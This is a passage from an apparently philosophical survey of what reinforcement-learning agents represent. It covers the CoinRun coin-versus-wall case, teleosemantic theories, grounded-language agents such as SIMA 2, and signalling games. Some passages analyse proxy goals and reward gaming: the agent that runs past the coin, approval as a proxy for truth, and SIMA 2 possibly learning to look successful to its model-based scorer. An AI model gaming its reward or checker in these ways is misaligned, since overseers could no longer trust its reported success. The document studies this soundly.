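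Whyte replied that a desire is for what would satisfy it in this way under normal conditions. He defined these as conditions in which the result would stay the same however much the agent's senses improved. If Prema could taste the difference, imitation cherries would no longer satisfy her. "Normal" cannot mean "usual", since people may usually be mistaken. Nor can it refer to the conditions under which the desire ends only when it is fulfilled, because that would make the account circular again.

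Anandi Hattiangadi objected in 2007 that one can't say what counts as an improvement without knowing what Prema wants. Whyte could answer that an improvement is simply an ability to tell more things apart, but then far too many abilities count. What Prema would do if she could see subatomic particles is irrelevant to a desire for cherries. A finer sense of taste might even change her desire, so that she wanted only cherries of a certain acidity. To pick out the relevant improvements, one must already know that the desire is for real cherries.

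A more recent proposal starts with sensory inclinations, such as hunger, thirst and itches, which are simpler than a desire for cherries. Internal states satisfy these inclinations, such as the experience of a cherry-like taste. Imitation cherries do satisfy an inclination to have that experience, and cherries hidden in a handbag do not, so neither counterexample arises. Whyte's original definition then works for these inclinations without appealing to normal conditions.

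On this theory, the simplest perceptual states represent whatever must be true for the resulting behaviour to satisfy the inclination, for example that a small, round thing in front of the animal will taste of cherry. These states can be wrong, as when the thing is a painted stone. More complex desires, including the desire for real cherries, come later and depend on these first states. The least developed part of the theory is how an animal gets from these states to the more complex desires.

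### Which theories say the agent is wrong

Suppose the coin is behind the agent, and the agent is still running right. On Whyte's original definition of a basic desire, the agent's desire, if it has one, is for the coin, because touching the coin ended the level and reinforced the moves that had led there. Reaching the wall without touching the coin would not have done so. Running right gets the coin if the coin is to the right, so the state that makes the agent run right is then a false belief that the coin is to the right.

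The definition does not quite fit the agent. Touching the coin ended the game, so it is hard to tell whether it satisfied a desire or only interrupted one, as a blow might. Also, nothing is reinforced after training, so the definition has to apply to the agent as it was during training.

Millikan's theory also implies an error about the coin. Running right earned a reward in the past because the coin was there, just as the frog's strikes fed it because they caught food. Shea's theory probably implies the same, since tracking the wall helped the agent only because the coin was next to it. On Neander's theory, the critic's state, at least, represents something like the look of the end wall, and is correct when the wall is there. This is because the critic's estimates hardly responded to the coin, and training could not have selected a response the network did not have.

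The actor may also simply tend to go right, without representing a coin or a wall. Armstrong's crude program got the coin more than half the time without representing anything. The agent's dodging is better evidence of representation in CoinRun, because it had to adjust its jumps to where the monsters and holes were.

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, offer a test of intention based only on behaviour. Alice waters her plants to make them grow. If they were certain to grow anyway, she would stop, which shows that she intended them to grow. In CoinRun, the test is to guarantee the agent the coin and see whether its behaviour changes. With the coin directly in front of it, the standard agent still headed for the end of the level, so Ward and colleagues conclude that it did not intend to get the coin. An agent trained with the coin in varied places did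 change its behaviour, so it passed the test. These results don't contradict Millikan or Whyte, whose theories are about what made the agent's behaviour succeed rather than what it now depends on.

More training data of the original kind could not settle what the agent represents. A second version of CoinRun could reward the agent for reaching the place next to the wall, where the coin also happens to be. If training began from the same random starting values, the agent would see the same pixels, make the same moves and receive the same rewards in every level, and the result would be exactly the same network. Yet on Whyte's theory, the network trained on the original version has a false belief about the coin, while the one trained on the second version has a true belief about the end of the level.

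This is Fodor's objection about flies and small, dark things, in a form that someone could program. A defender can reply that the two histories differ, because in the first game the coin caused the reward, and if the coin had moved during training, the reward would have moved with it. This difference is real, and a theory may use it to assign content, but it had no effect on the network, so it cannot help explain anything the network does. I think this is a serious problem for a theory that is supposed to explain behaviour.

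Varying the coin's position between levels removes the ambiguity between the coin and the end of the level. A policy of running to the end then loses reward, and training can favour a network that responds to the coin. On both Neander's theory and Millikan's, that network can be said to represent the coin. The ambiguity remains for other pairs, such as the coin and its colour. The same problem can arise when training rewards human approval as a proxy for truth.

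The coin is only part of a game, but the game stores the coin's position outside the agent's network, so the network can be wrong about it. SHRDLU's records could not be wrong about its blocks in this way, because the blocks existed only in those records.

### Functions and goals

So far I have assumed that the agent has something like a desire. Butlin (2022) argues in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* that reinforcement learning produces systems with goals of their own, and that supervised learning does not.

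Butlin starts from Dretske's account of action. A bird has a visual state that correlates with red pellets, and it learns to peck when in that state because the pellets turn out to be good to eat. Dretske thought that behaviour learned in this way was enough for agency. Butlin objects that AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, meets the same conditions but does not seem to be pursuing anything. Some pattern in the network correlates with pictures of pandas, and training connects that pattern to the label "panda" because of that correlation.

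What it lacks, according to Butlin, is any way to learn that one output is useful for the sake of a later one. Its answer does not affect which picture comes next, and training compares each answer only with the correct label for that picture. A reinforcement learner's action changes the situation it faces next, and an action that earns nothing now may make a large reward possible later. Q-learning, a common method, deals with this by keeping an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s. After each action it moves the estimate in the direction of this error:

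R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new situation, a′ is the best action there, and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. If an action leads to a situation with a high estimate, the action's estimate rises, even if the action itself earned nothing. Over many games, credit for a reward passes back to the earlier actions that made it possible. The CoinRun agents used a different algorithm but faced the same problem. Jumping over a hole early in the level earned nothing, so the agent had to learn to do it from the reward for the coin at the end.

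Butlin concludes that supervised learning and reinforcement learning both give parts of a network functions, but that only reinforcement learning gives the whole system a goal. Having a function is not enough to make something an agent, since a heart has one and is not an agent. The hardest case for his view is a network trained by supervised learning to copy a reinforcement learner's every move. Butlin says the copy is not an agent, because the usefulness of the moves explains only why they were in its training data. A copy of the CoinRun agent would therefore run past the coin as the original does, but it would not be failing at a goal of its own. A reinforcement learner, by contrast, remains an agent after its training stops.

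Someone who thinks agency depends on what a system can do now will reject Butlin's view, but it does explain why running past the coin is a failure for the agent as well as a disappointment for its designers. It doesn't show that any state in the agent is about the coin. Butlin sets representation aside, and AlexNet's "panda" pattern might represent something even though AlexNet has no goals.

Butlin's later paper, *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency* (2023), argues that systems which use a model of their environment to look ahead may even act for reasons. The CoinRun agents had no separate model of this kind.

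### Whether it is all about the reward

If the goal is simply more reward, perhaps the agent's states are only about a number. Rusanen, Lappi and colleagues (2021) give some support to this worry in *Action control, forward models and expected rewards*, arguing that a reinforcement learner's value estimates represent expected reward, not objects in its surroundings. When a monkey gets a grapefruit for doing a task, the reward in the technical sense is more like the pleasure than the fruit. If the learner has a model that predicts what will happen next, they argue, the model represents the simplified environment defined for the algorithm, which may not match the real one.

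This seems right for the critic in CoinRun, which also provides a clear case of error. The critic's output was meant to estimate future reward, but it was high at an end wall with no coin, where no reward followed. We can call this a mistake without deciding whether the critic represents walls or coins.

Suppose the agent desires only the reward number, much as a sensory inclination is only for a certain experience. For running right to produce that number, the coin still has to be to the right, so on success semantics the agent's belief can be about the coin even if its desire is not. Rusanen and colleagues themselves point out that a robot hand reaching for a leaf has to take account of where the leaf is and how big it is.

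This reply depends on the reward being hard to get without the coin. The CoinRun agent could not change its score directly, so it had to reach the coin. If it could have overwritten the score, running right might have succeeded without a coin, and the argument that the agent represents the coin would be much weaker.

### Whether content can explain success

Peter Godfrey-Smith raised a different worry in 1996. We ordinarily explain people's success by saying that their beliefs were true. For example, Mary avoided being poisoned because she was right about the food. But if a belief's content is defined as whatever makes the resulting action succeed, this explanation seems to amount only to saying that she succeeded because the conditions for success were met.

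Fisher replies in *Representational Content and the Keys to Success* that attributing content can explain success well even on theories of this kind. He also argues that content can explain success only if a theory ties content to success.

CoinRun suggests how explaining an agent's success by what it represents could be informative. Suppose two agents both reach a coin at the end of a level, one trained in the original way and the other on varied levels. If we say that the second succeeded because it correctly represented where the coin was, we imply that it would have gone elsewhere if the coin had been elsewhere. We can test this claim about how the agent works by moving the coin. The same claim is false of the first agent, which reached the coin only because the coin happened to be where it was already going. If "represents the coin" meant only "is in a state that leads to the coin",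 the explanation would be uninformative, because both agents were in such a state on that level.

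## Agents that learn instructions by reward in simulated rooms and games

The CoinRun agents had the same goal in every level, so a habit of running right was enough to earn the reward. An agent that has to follow instructions needs more than a single habit. Suppose a room contains a pencil and a mug, and the agent is rewarded for fetching whichever one the instruction names. It can beat chance only if the word affects what it does.

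### Fetching the right object

In *Grounded Language Learning in a Simulated 3D World* (2017), Hermann, Hill and colleagues trained an agent of this kind at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory. The agent received an 84-by-84-pixel first-person picture of a simulated room and a one-word instruction. The 59 possible words covered shapes, colours, surface patterns, relative size ("larger") and relative shade ("darker"). Each room held two objects. The agent received a reward of 1 for walking up to the object that fitted the word and a reward of −1 for choosing the other. A new episode then began with different objects.

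The network had four parts, which the researchers trained together. A vision module turned each picture into a list of numbers, a language module did the same for the instruction, and a mixing module combined the two lists. An action module, which kept some memory of earlier steps, then chose the next movement and estimated how much reward was still to come. Unlike SHRDLU, the network started with no links between words and objects.

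The agent learned nothing from reward alone, even after millions of episodes. The reward came only when the agent chose an object, and at first it hardly depended on the words. An agent that can't yet tell an object from a wall will bump into the right object about as often as the wrong one, whatever the instruction. Changing how it handles the word "pencil" makes no difference until it can see and approach pencils. In a later test that fits this explanation, an agent that already knew just two shape words learned twenty new ones much faster than one starting from scratch, and an agent that already knew twenty was faster still.

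The researchers therefore trained the network on four additional tasks. In one, it predicted the next picture from the current picture and the agent's movement. In another, it predicted the words of the instruction from what was in view. The other two gave it practice at estimating rewards. The agent trained on all four tasks learned fastest.

Predicting the instruction from the picture is close to what CELL did with toys and speech. This prediction task links "pencil" to the look of pencils because the two occur together, whether or not the agent fetches one. So the agent learned part of the link between word and object from correlation rather than from success. Shea can accept this, because on his theory it doesn't matter how a correlation arose, as long as it explains the success that feedback has stabilised. But the result counts against the simple idea that reward alone can turn a meaningless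 word into a word about pencils.

### Instructions the agent had never received

An agent might learn "red pencil" as a single label, with no separate meaning for "red". To test this, Hermann's team left about a tenth of the colour-shape pairs out of training. Agents trained on single words and the remaining pairs could follow instructions that used the new pairs. Agents trained only on pairs, which had never received "red" or "pencil" alone, could also follow them. Both objects in each test were pairs left out of training, so the agents could not succeed by ruling out a familiar one.

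This is good evidence that "red" made the same contribution to different phrases, but not of what that contribution was. The tests of "larger" and "smaller" address that question more directly. Agents learned these words with ten kinds of object, including balls and chairs, and then applied them almost perfectly to five other kinds, including ladders and mugs. They did less well at extending "lighter" and "darker" to new colours. Hermann and colleagues conclude that the agent tied its words to something more abstract than pixel activations or particular movements.

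The results rule out that the agent linked "larger" to a fixed pattern of pixels. But in the basic version of the task, the agent started at the same distance from both objects. If that was also true here, the larger object always took up more of the first picture, and the agent could have learned "larger" as "covering more of the picture". Starting the agent next to the smaller object would test whether it had learned this meaning or actual size.

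In *Environmental drivers of systematicity and generalisation in a situated agent*, Hill, Lampinen and colleagues (2019) rewarded an agent for finding a box when told to find a box, and for finding the other object when told to find something that was not a box. When they taught "not" with only six objects, the agent followed it correctly for other objects just 40% of the time. This is worse than guessing, because the agent tended to go to the very object it was told not to find. It had plainly learned the wrong meaning of "not". The figure rose to 60% with 40 training objects and 78% with 100.

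The researchers suspect that the agent took "not a box" to mean the other objects it had learned to negate. That reading earned full reward in training, so it was a proxy for negation, as the end wall was for the coin. Adding more objects made this shortcut less successful.

### Seeing the room from above or from within

The same paper tests whether an agent's point of view affects how well it generalises. The agents worked in a simulated room where they could pick things up and put them down. In one task, they learned to lift ten objects and to put three of them on a bed, and were then tested on putting the other seven there.

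Agents that saw the room as a flat grid from above, with themselves as a moving figure, succeeded 40% of the time. Success rose to 60% when the researchers centred the picture on the agent, so that the room scrolled past as it moved, and was 63% in a three-dimensional room with a first-person view. Most of the three-dimensional room's advantage therefore came from the point of view. Hiding part of the grid did not help by itself in further experiments. Centring the picture probably helps because a bed one step ahead then looks the same wherever the agent is in the room, so the agent can reuse what it has learned.

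Moving around helped too. Hill and colleagues trained one network on still pictures of two objects to answer whether, for example, the red ball was on the left or the right. It was correct for 80% of new colour-shape pairs. An agent with nearly the same network, which had to walk to the object, was correct for all of them. The researchers' explanation is that a walking agent gets many different views of each object, which amounts to having more training data. The result therefore doesn't show that acting on the world gives words a firmer connection to it, because a network shown film of the same walks might have done just as well.

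### A name learned from one encounter

Children can often pick up a word after hearing it once. Hill, Tieleman and colleagues (2020), in *Grounded Language Learning Fast and Slow*, built a task that requires an agent to do the same. At the start of each episode, the agent looked at three objects in a room and received a sentence such as "This is a dax" for each one as it looked. The program then moved everything and gave an instruction such as "Pick up a dax". The agent earned a reward of 1 for picking up the right object and a small reward for looking at each object beforehand. The program reassigned the nonsense names in every episode, so remembering them from earlier episodes didn't help.

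Guessing gives 33%, and every agent trained without an extra signal stayed at about that level, even after a billion steps. Two designs reached 98% when the network also had to reconstruct the picture and words it had just received, the same kind of signal that Hermann's team had needed. One of these designs stored each sentence together with the view that came with it, so that "dax" in the instruction could retrieve the sight of the dax. Agents trained on twenty objects did almost as well with objects they had never seen. Accuracy fell with more objects in the room, to about 70% with five and 50% with eight.

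The network's parameters did not change between the naming and the request, and no reward had reinforced a link between "dax" and that object. Yet picking up the wrong object was clearly a mistake. Teleosemantics can explain this the same way it explains the honeybee's dance. A dance about a patch of flowers that no bee has danced about before still has a meaning, because evolution favoured the general rule that relates dances to places. Similarly, training favoured a general procedure for storing and using names, and that procedure gives "dax" its content on each occasion.

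In the ordinary task, "dax" could name one object or a whole kind of object. The researchers tested whether agents would extend a new name to other objects of the same kind by introducing one member of a category and then asking for a different one, much as a child might have to apply "cup" to a cup of another design. The agents chose correctly about 55% of the time. After training in which the reward required such extension, they reached 88%. How broadly the agents applied a new name therefore depended on what earlier rewards had required.

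When the rewards are consistent with more than one meaning of a word, the design of the network can determine which one the agent learns. Young children tend to assume that a new word refers to an object's shape. *Understanding Early Word Learning in Situated Artificial Agents* (2017) reports that an agent trained equally on eight shape words and eight colour words tended instead to interpret new words as referring to colour.

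### Language models as players

All these agents had to learn words from scratch. Once large language models were available, researchers could start with a network that already used words competently and study what training it with reward would change.

BabyAI is a simulated grid of small rooms containing keys, balls, boxes and doors. Carta, Romac and colleagues (2023), in *Grounding Large Language Models in Interactive Environments with Online Reinforcement Learning*, replaced its pictures with sentences, for example that there is a yellow box two steps left and one step forward. The player was Flan-T5, a language model with 780 million parameters. At each step the model received the goal, the latest descriptions and a list of six commands, such as "turn left" and "pick up". Its own word probabilities determined the choice. For a command a consisting of the words w₁ and w₂, after a prompt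 p,

P(a | p) = P(w₁ | p) × P(w₂ | p, w₁)

The program rescaled the results for the six commands to add up to 1, then used them as the probabilities of choosing each command. It earned a reward of 1 − 0.9N/H for finishing a task in N of the H permitted steps. Training made the successful commands more probable in similar situations.

The model succeeded in 80% of tasks after 250,000 steps and in 90% after about 600,000. A version with only its initial word vectors pre-trained was still below 20% after 1.5 million steps. Pre-training therefore gave the model most of the help that Hermann's team had needed prediction exercises to provide.

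Reward taught Flan-T5 a good deal about this environment, but largely in terms of the exact words used in training. When the researchers replaced the commands with synonyms, such as "move ahead" for "go forward", the trained model succeeded 12% of the time and the original model 1%. When asked to pick up two objects in order, a new combination of familiar tasks, the trained model succeeded 12% of the time, compared with 7% for the original and 5% for random commands. In a French version of the simplest task, the trained model succeeded only 2% of the time, compared with 30% for random commands.

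Two other tests provide more evidence about content. In one, the researchers swapped two commands, so that "turn left" turned the agent right. The model soon lost its initial tendency and learned about as fast as before. If feedback determines content, the model's command "turn left" came to mean turning right, despite its English meaning.

In the other test, the objects had invented names such as "faze dax", and the trained model's success fell by only 13%. Carta and colleagues take this as evidence that the model had grounded the words describing the layout, such as "steps" and "in front". That is plausible, since the model had to use those words to navigate. But the test also suggests that the nouns needed no grounding. To go to the faze dax, the model only had to find the same two words in the description and follow the directions next to them. It could have treated "ball" the same way,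 without any state that was about balls.

Carta and colleagues call what their training achieves "functional grounding". A model has it when its internal processing fits the workings of an environment, which can be simulated, well enough to solve problems there. As the nouns show, a model can have functional grounding even if some of the words it uses aren't about anything.

### SIMA 2 and the agents of 2026

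*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, Google DeepMind, 2025) applied the method to commercial video games. The agent started as a small version of Gemini, Google's general-purpose model, which accepts pictures as well as text. It first learned to imitate people from recordings of their play, which included instructions and keyboard and mouse movements. It then learned by reinforcement on tasks that each combined a saved game situation, an instruction and a program to check the result. The agent saw the game only through the screen.

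Its predecessor, SIMA 1, had learned its vocabulary entirely from descriptions of gameplay. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often and came close to human players in the games it had trained on. The difference was clearest in ASKA, a Viking game that neither agent had trained on. SIMA 1 had trouble finding a campfire there because it looked unfamiliar, while SIMA 2 noticed one in the distance, walked over and reported finding it. SIMA 2 also followed instructions in French, although all its gameplay instructions had been in English. Flan-T5 had done poorly in French after reward training. When given an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji, SIMA 2 chopped down a tree. Its training mixed gameplay with data from Gemini's pre-training, which the team found crucial for preserving the model's existing abilities.

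In 2025, the small Gemini model succeeded in 3.2% of the tasks without game training and a larger one in 7.0%, and the SIMA Team concluded that pre-training does not produce this kind of competence. That conclusion no longer seems to hold. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Game Generation to Game Playing*, tested off-the-shelf models on instructions in Minecraft, and Gemini 4 Argon succeeded 82.7% of the time, more than any of the specialised game agents in the comparison. The two sets of tasks are different, so the figures don't measure the improvement exactly. They also don't show that training on text and pictures is enough, since the newer models have probably had a good deal of reinforcement learning on other tasks.

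A specialised agent can also learn without reward. *NitroGen* (2026) describes one that learned by imitation from 40,000 hours of video of more than a thousand games. Liu's team used only 150 hours, none of it from human players. A language model wrote small games and, for each one, a scripted teacher that could read every object's position from the game's records. A network then learned to imitate the teachers' key presses from the screen alone. It succeeded in 69.6% of the Minecraft tasks, compared with 64.5% for the best earlier agent, whose training included human play and reinforcement learning.

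The training still depended partly on success, because a program discarded every recording in which the teacher failed. But the successes were the teacher's, so it is unclear whether Shea's theory would count this as learning from feedback. On Butlin's view the network, however well it played, would be a copy without goals of its own.

Liu and colleagues also tried to ensure that players had to follow the instructions to succeed. They built pairs of tasks with identical scenes, where the player was told to shoot all the red targets in one and all the blue targets in the other, and checked that following the wrong instruction failed. They screened out games that a player could often win by holding down the forward key. These checks guard against the weakness of the original CoinRun levels, where a player could succeed without responding to the goal.

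### What the words are about

These agents received information about pencils and campfires only as pixels or text, much as Dretske's bacteria detected sediment only through the magnetic field. But the reward for fetching a pencil depended on the game's record of which object the agent had reached. Although a pencil looks very different from different distances and angles, the rewarded actions all involved reaching a pencil. Most theories that allow a state to represent something distant therefore imply that the agent's state is about the object, not the picture. The case for this is weaker where some feature of the picture always accompanied the right answer, as may have happened with "larger".

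In Hermann's room, the agent's word "pencil" is about a virtual object, a set of data that the game program used to draw pictures and to decide what the agent could touch. The word cannot be about real pencils, because the agent had never dealt with them and no reward had depended on them. Some philosophers, including David Chalmers in *Reality+* (2022), hold that virtual objects are real things made of data. Even someone who finds this odd can accept that the agent could be wrong about virtual objects, as the CoinRun agent could be about the coin. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) describes a widely shared requirement for grounding, that an agent's internal workings be causally connected to its environment without an observer in between, and an agent in a simulated room can meet this requirement.

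However, the meanings learned this way are thin. A virtual pencil had a shape, a colour and a position, but nobody could write with it. Hill's team note that lifting an object took the same movements for almost any shape. Training could not give "pencil" any meaning that depended on differences the simulation left out.

"Campfire" is a harder case because Gemini had encountered the word in pre-training, in text and pictures about real fires. If that was enough to make the word refer to real campfires, SIMA 2 may have extended it to virtual ones, as human players do when they call something on the screen a campfire without expecting it to be warm. Otherwise, game training may have connected the word to something for the first time, but only to virtual campfires. The success in ASKA fits both accounts, though it shows that the word was not tied to the look of campfires in the training games.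 To test whether the word is tied to appearance more generally, one could reward an agent for cooking food and include painted campfires that give no heat.

SIMA 2 also navigated to named places and objects in realistic scenes from Genie 3, a network that generates a world frame by frame as the player moves. An ordinary game records where each object is, such as a mushroom. Genie 3 has no such record, so when a mushroom goes out of view, all that remains of it is whatever would lead the network to draw it again. The agent's belief that the mushroom is behind it can still be wrong, but only about what the network would generate if the agent turned round.

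The remaining possibility is that the words are about whatever earns the reward. In simple research environments, a program can check the game's records to see whether the agent has lifted the cube. Commercial games rarely give access to those records, so the SIMA Team's automatic tests mostly looked for messages on the screen. A message might appear by accident, so the team began requiring it to stay there for several seconds and, in some tasks, requiring the agent to then stop acting.

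When SIMA 2 trains itself, its reward is tied even less closely to the game. In ASKA, one Gemini model proposed tasks and another scored videos of the attempts from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success. SIMA 2 at first passed less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks. After several rounds of training it passed them all, and its average score was higher than that of experienced human players. But the model that gave these scores had also supplied the reward, so the agent could have improved just by learning to look successful. Progress in the game is better evidence, because players have to gather materials and make tools before they can build anything substantial. With a person giving the instructions, the self-trained agent got much further than the original SIMA 2 and built a shelter within an hour.

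## Signalling games: agents that invent their own words

In the experiments described so far, people or programs supplied the words. Two agents can also start with meaningless signals and settle on a use for them, because both earn a reward when one responds correctly to the other. The signals get no meaning from English or a programmer, so if they come to be about something, the feedback is the obvious explanation.

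### Lewis's game

The philosopher David Lewis introduced the basic model in his book *Convention* (1969). He wanted to defend the idea that words have their meanings by convention against W. V. Quine's attack. According to Planer and Godfrey-Smith's *Communication and Representation Understood as Sender-Receiver Coordination* (2020), Lewis started from simple cases such as Paul Revere's lantern code in the American Revolution. One lantern meant that British troops were coming by land, and two meant by sea.

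A signalling game has a sender and a receiver. The sender observes the state of the world and chooses a signal. The receiver observes the signal, but not the state, and chooses an act. Both then get a payoff that depends on the state and the act. In the standard version, each state has one correct act, and the players gain only if the receiver performs it.

Lewis called a code a "signalling system" if each state has its own signal and the receiver responds to each signal with the correct act. Two lanterns for land and one for sea would have worked just as well, so the choice between the codes is a matter of convention. Once the players have such a code, neither can do better by changing only their own half of it.

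Lewis's players were rational and knew what game they were playing. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes how Brian Skyrms later replaced their reasoning with natural selection or simple learning. In Skyrms's version, nobody has to intend a signal to mean anything, because the results of earlier signals determine how the players use signals later.

### Learning to signal by drawing balls

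The smallest interesting game has two equally likely states (1 and 2), two signals (A and B) and two acts (1 and 2). The correct act has the same number as the state.

The sender has one urn for each state, and each urn starts with one ball marked A and one marked B. The receiver has one urn for each signal, and each starts with one ball marked 1 and one marked 2. In every round, the sender draws a ball from the urn for the current state and sends the signal marked on it. The receiver draws a ball from the urn for that signal and performs the act marked on it. Both put their balls back, and each adds another ball of the same kind to the urn they drew from only if the act was correct.

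At first they succeed half the time, by luck. Suppose that in the first round the state is 2, the sender draws A and the receiver draws 2. The sender's urn for state 2 now holds two As and one B, and the receiver's urn for A holds two 2s and one 1. The chance of success in the next round is

½(½ × ⅓ + ½ × ½) + ½(⅔ × ⅔ + ⅓ × ½) = 37/72,

or about 51.4%. The first bracket is for state 1 and the second for state 2. If the next success comes from using B in state 1, the chance rises to 5/9, or 55.6%.

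Meanwhile, the signals have begun to carry information about the state, as smoke does about fire. A standard measure of how much a signal M carries is

I(M) = Σ P(S|M) log₂ [P(S|M) / P(S)],

where the sum runs over the states S. After those two successes, signal A makes state 2 twice as likely as state 1, which amounts to 0.08 bits. If the sender eventually sends A only in state 2, the sum has a single term, log₂(1/0.5), which is one bit. One bit is exactly enough to settle a choice between two equally likely possibilities.

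| Sender's urn for state 1 | Sender's urn for state 2 | Chance of success | Information in signal A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 A, 1 B | 1 A, 1 B | 50% | 0 bits |
| 1 A, 2 B | 2 A, 1 B | 55.6% | 0.08 bits |
| 1 A, 9 B | 9 A, 1 B | 82% | 0.53 bits |
| Nearly all B | Nearly all A | Nearly 100% | Nearly 1 bit |

*Learning to signal* (Argiento, Pemantle and colleagues, 2009) proved that, with probability 1, the share of successful rounds approaches 100% as play continues. The players therefore don't get stuck with a sender who ignores the state and a receiver who ignores the signal, even though neither could do better by changing alone. If the urns start with one ball of each kind, the players are equally likely to end up with either of the two possible codes.

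The proof uses the quantity

Q = x₁ₐx₂ᵦ − x₁ᵦx₂ₐ,

where x₁ₐ is the share of all the sender's balls that are As in the urn for state 1, and so on. Q is zero when both urns hold the same mixture, so that the signal says nothing about the state. Argiento and colleagues showed that whenever Q is above zero it tends to rise, and whenever it is below zero it tends to fall. Any accidental leaning towards one code therefore tends to grow.

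### Codes that are only good enough

With more than two states, the players can settle on an imperfect code. *The Role of Forgetting in the Evolution and Learning of Language* (Barrett and Zollman, 2008) describes one for three equally likely states. The sender uses signal 1 in both state 1 and state 2, and uses signals 2 and 3 interchangeably in state 3. The receiver answers signal 1 by choosing act 1 or act 2 at random, and answers the other two signals with act 3. They always succeed in state 3 and succeed half the time in the other states, so they succeed two thirds of the time overall.

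This code wastes a signal, but the sender can't repair it alone. If she starts using a different signal for each state, the receiver still answers signal 2 with act 3. The two then always fail in state 2, and their success rate falls to one half.

In Barrett and Zollman's simulations, some players with urns were still succeeding less than 80% of the time after a million rounds. This happened in 9.6% of runs with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Hu, Skyrms and Tarrès (2011), in *Reinforcement learning in signaling game*, proved that more rounds would not always fix this. In larger games, learning has a positive probability of ending in a code where several signals share one state or several states share one signal.

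Forgetting helps players develop a good code. In one version of the eight-state game, players added two balls after a success and removed one after a failure. The share of runs in the highest band of success rates rose from 41% to 89%, because early partial successes no longer kept a poor code in place permanently.

Reward can thus give a signal a stable use without making it precise. In the three-state code, signal 1 means that the state is 1 or 2, and nothing in the game pushes the players to be more exact.

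### The Talking Heads experiment

In the urn game, the state is a number that the program gives the sender. Luc Steels, an AI researcher in Brussels and Paris, had machines play a similar game about things in front of their cameras. *The Talking Heads experiment* describes his experiment, which ran from 1999 to 2001. The "heads" were movable cameras aimed at geometric figures on a white background. Software agents travelled over the internet between sites in cities including Antwerp, Paris and Tokyo, and used the cameras there to play naming games with each other. Members of the public could also play and influence the vocabulary.

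Steels (2008), in *The symbol grounding problem has been solved, so what's next?*, explains the method with a later game about colour samples on a table, which walking robots could play. A round goes as follows:

1. The speaker chooses a sample and looks for a colour category that fits it and none of the others. If it has none, it creates a new one.
2. It says its word for that category. If it has no word, it makes one up from random syllables, such as "wabado".
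3. The hearer finds the category it connects with the word, looks for a sample that fits, and points.
4. The speaker indicates whether this is the sample it chose.

After a success, both robots strengthen the link between the word and the category and weaken competing links. After a failure, they weaken the link they used. They also adjust the scores of the categories. In a population of 20 agents, this led to a shared vocabulary and almost complete success. Agents that practised telling colours apart without naming them also learned to tell them apart, but their categories varied much more between agents.

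Steels concluded that the symbol grounding problem had been solved. He conceded that Shakey, a robot from around 1970, already acted on commands about real objects, but its designers had worked out what "pyramid" and "big" should mean. Deb Roy's robots learned words from examples, but people chose the examples and supplied the words. Steels argued that the meanings came from people in both cases. His own robots created their own categories and words and negotiated a shared use for them.

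In the printed discussion after the paper, Lawrence Shapiro doubted that the game needed a body in any strong sense, since people could play it sitting around a table. Steels replied that even at a table, players would have to see and point, and that players who see a scene from different positions have a reason to develop phrases like "your left". Friedemann Pulvermüller asked what the agents gain by agreeing on their words, and Steels answered that without agreement they would fail to communicate.

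That answer is right, but it also suggests that the robots needed the words for very little. Steels writes that a feature has meaning for someone if it matters to them, as a mushroom's colour does if it shows whether the mushroom is poisonous. Colour mattered to his robots only because the game required them to tell samples apart. People had also written the rules of the game, including what counted as success.

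Steels counts a symbol as grounded if the agent has a method, such as a classifier, for deciding what the symbol applies to. By itself, this criterion is close to Harnad's proposal, which doesn't explain what would make a classifier wrong. But unlike Roy's program CELL, Steels's robots used their words in a task that could fail. When a robot pointed to the wrong sample, the failure changed the link between its word and its category. And because the two robots saw the table from different places, a word worked only if it led both of them to the same sample. This makes a good case that the words were about the colours of the samples, even though Steels's claim that the whole symbol grounding problem had been solved was too strong.

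### Networks that talk about pictures

In the 2010s, researchers used neural networks as the sender and receiver. Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, used photographs from 463 categories, such as cats, apples and cars. Both players received the same two pictures, and the sender was told which was the target. The sender then sent one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver, which got the pictures in random order, had to choose the target. Both earned a reward of 1 if it chose correctly.

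The networks soon succeeded almost every time. The researchers checked whether each symbol corresponded to one broad category, such as animals or vehicles. In the best case, 46% of the kinds of object belonged to the most common category for their symbol, compared with about 19% by chance. One type of sender used two symbols and still succeeded 99% of the time, apparently by roughly separating living things from non-living ones. Two symbols can be enough because the receiver only chooses between two pictures.

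To encourage more general meanings, the researchers next gave the players different pictures of the same two kinds of thing. If the target was a dog, the sender might see a Chihuahua and the receiver a Boston terrier. The symbols then matched the categories slightly better.

Teaching the sender some English had a larger effect. In half of its training rounds, the sender practised giving objects their usual names, using the same symbols as in the game. The match rose to 70%. The researchers also trained such a sender on a new set of pictures, most of which showed none of the things it had learned to name, and asked people to guess the target from the sender's word. They were right 68% of the time, compared with 50% for chance. When the target was a stretch of sea, the sender produced "dolphin", and all ten people chose the correct picture.

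Bouchacourt and Baroni (2018), in *How agents see things*, repeated the original game and measured which pictures each network represented as similar. After successful training, the similarities in the sender and receiver matched almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.98), but they correlated only weakly with those in the vision network that had supplied their input (0.33). Two avocados with similar representations in the vision network had very different ones in the sender, while the sender's representations of a cabin in a field and a telephone had become nearly the same.

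The researchers then replaced the lists of numbers that the vision network normally produced from the pictures with lists of random numbers. Players trained on identical pictures still succeeded 95% of the time, and those trained on different pictures of the same kinds succeeded 87% of the time. When the researchers kept the same pair of random inputs but switched which one was the target, the sender's preferred symbol changed in more than 99% of cases. The symbol evidently depended on a comparison between the two inputs, such as which had more of some low-level property.

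*Mutual influence between language and perception in multi-agent communication games* (2021) points out a limitation of experiments like this one. The players usually get their input from a fixed vision network, so the results show how the code relates to that network's output but give little evidence of how the players themselves would learn to see.

### When a code has parts

A code is compositional if each part makes the same contribution to different messages, as "red" did for Hermann's agents. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) tested when networks develop such a code. Their world had 64 objects, each with one of four colours, four shapes and four line styles. One network received an object, and the other had to report two specified features of it, which it could ask about in two rounds of single-symbol questions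 and answers.

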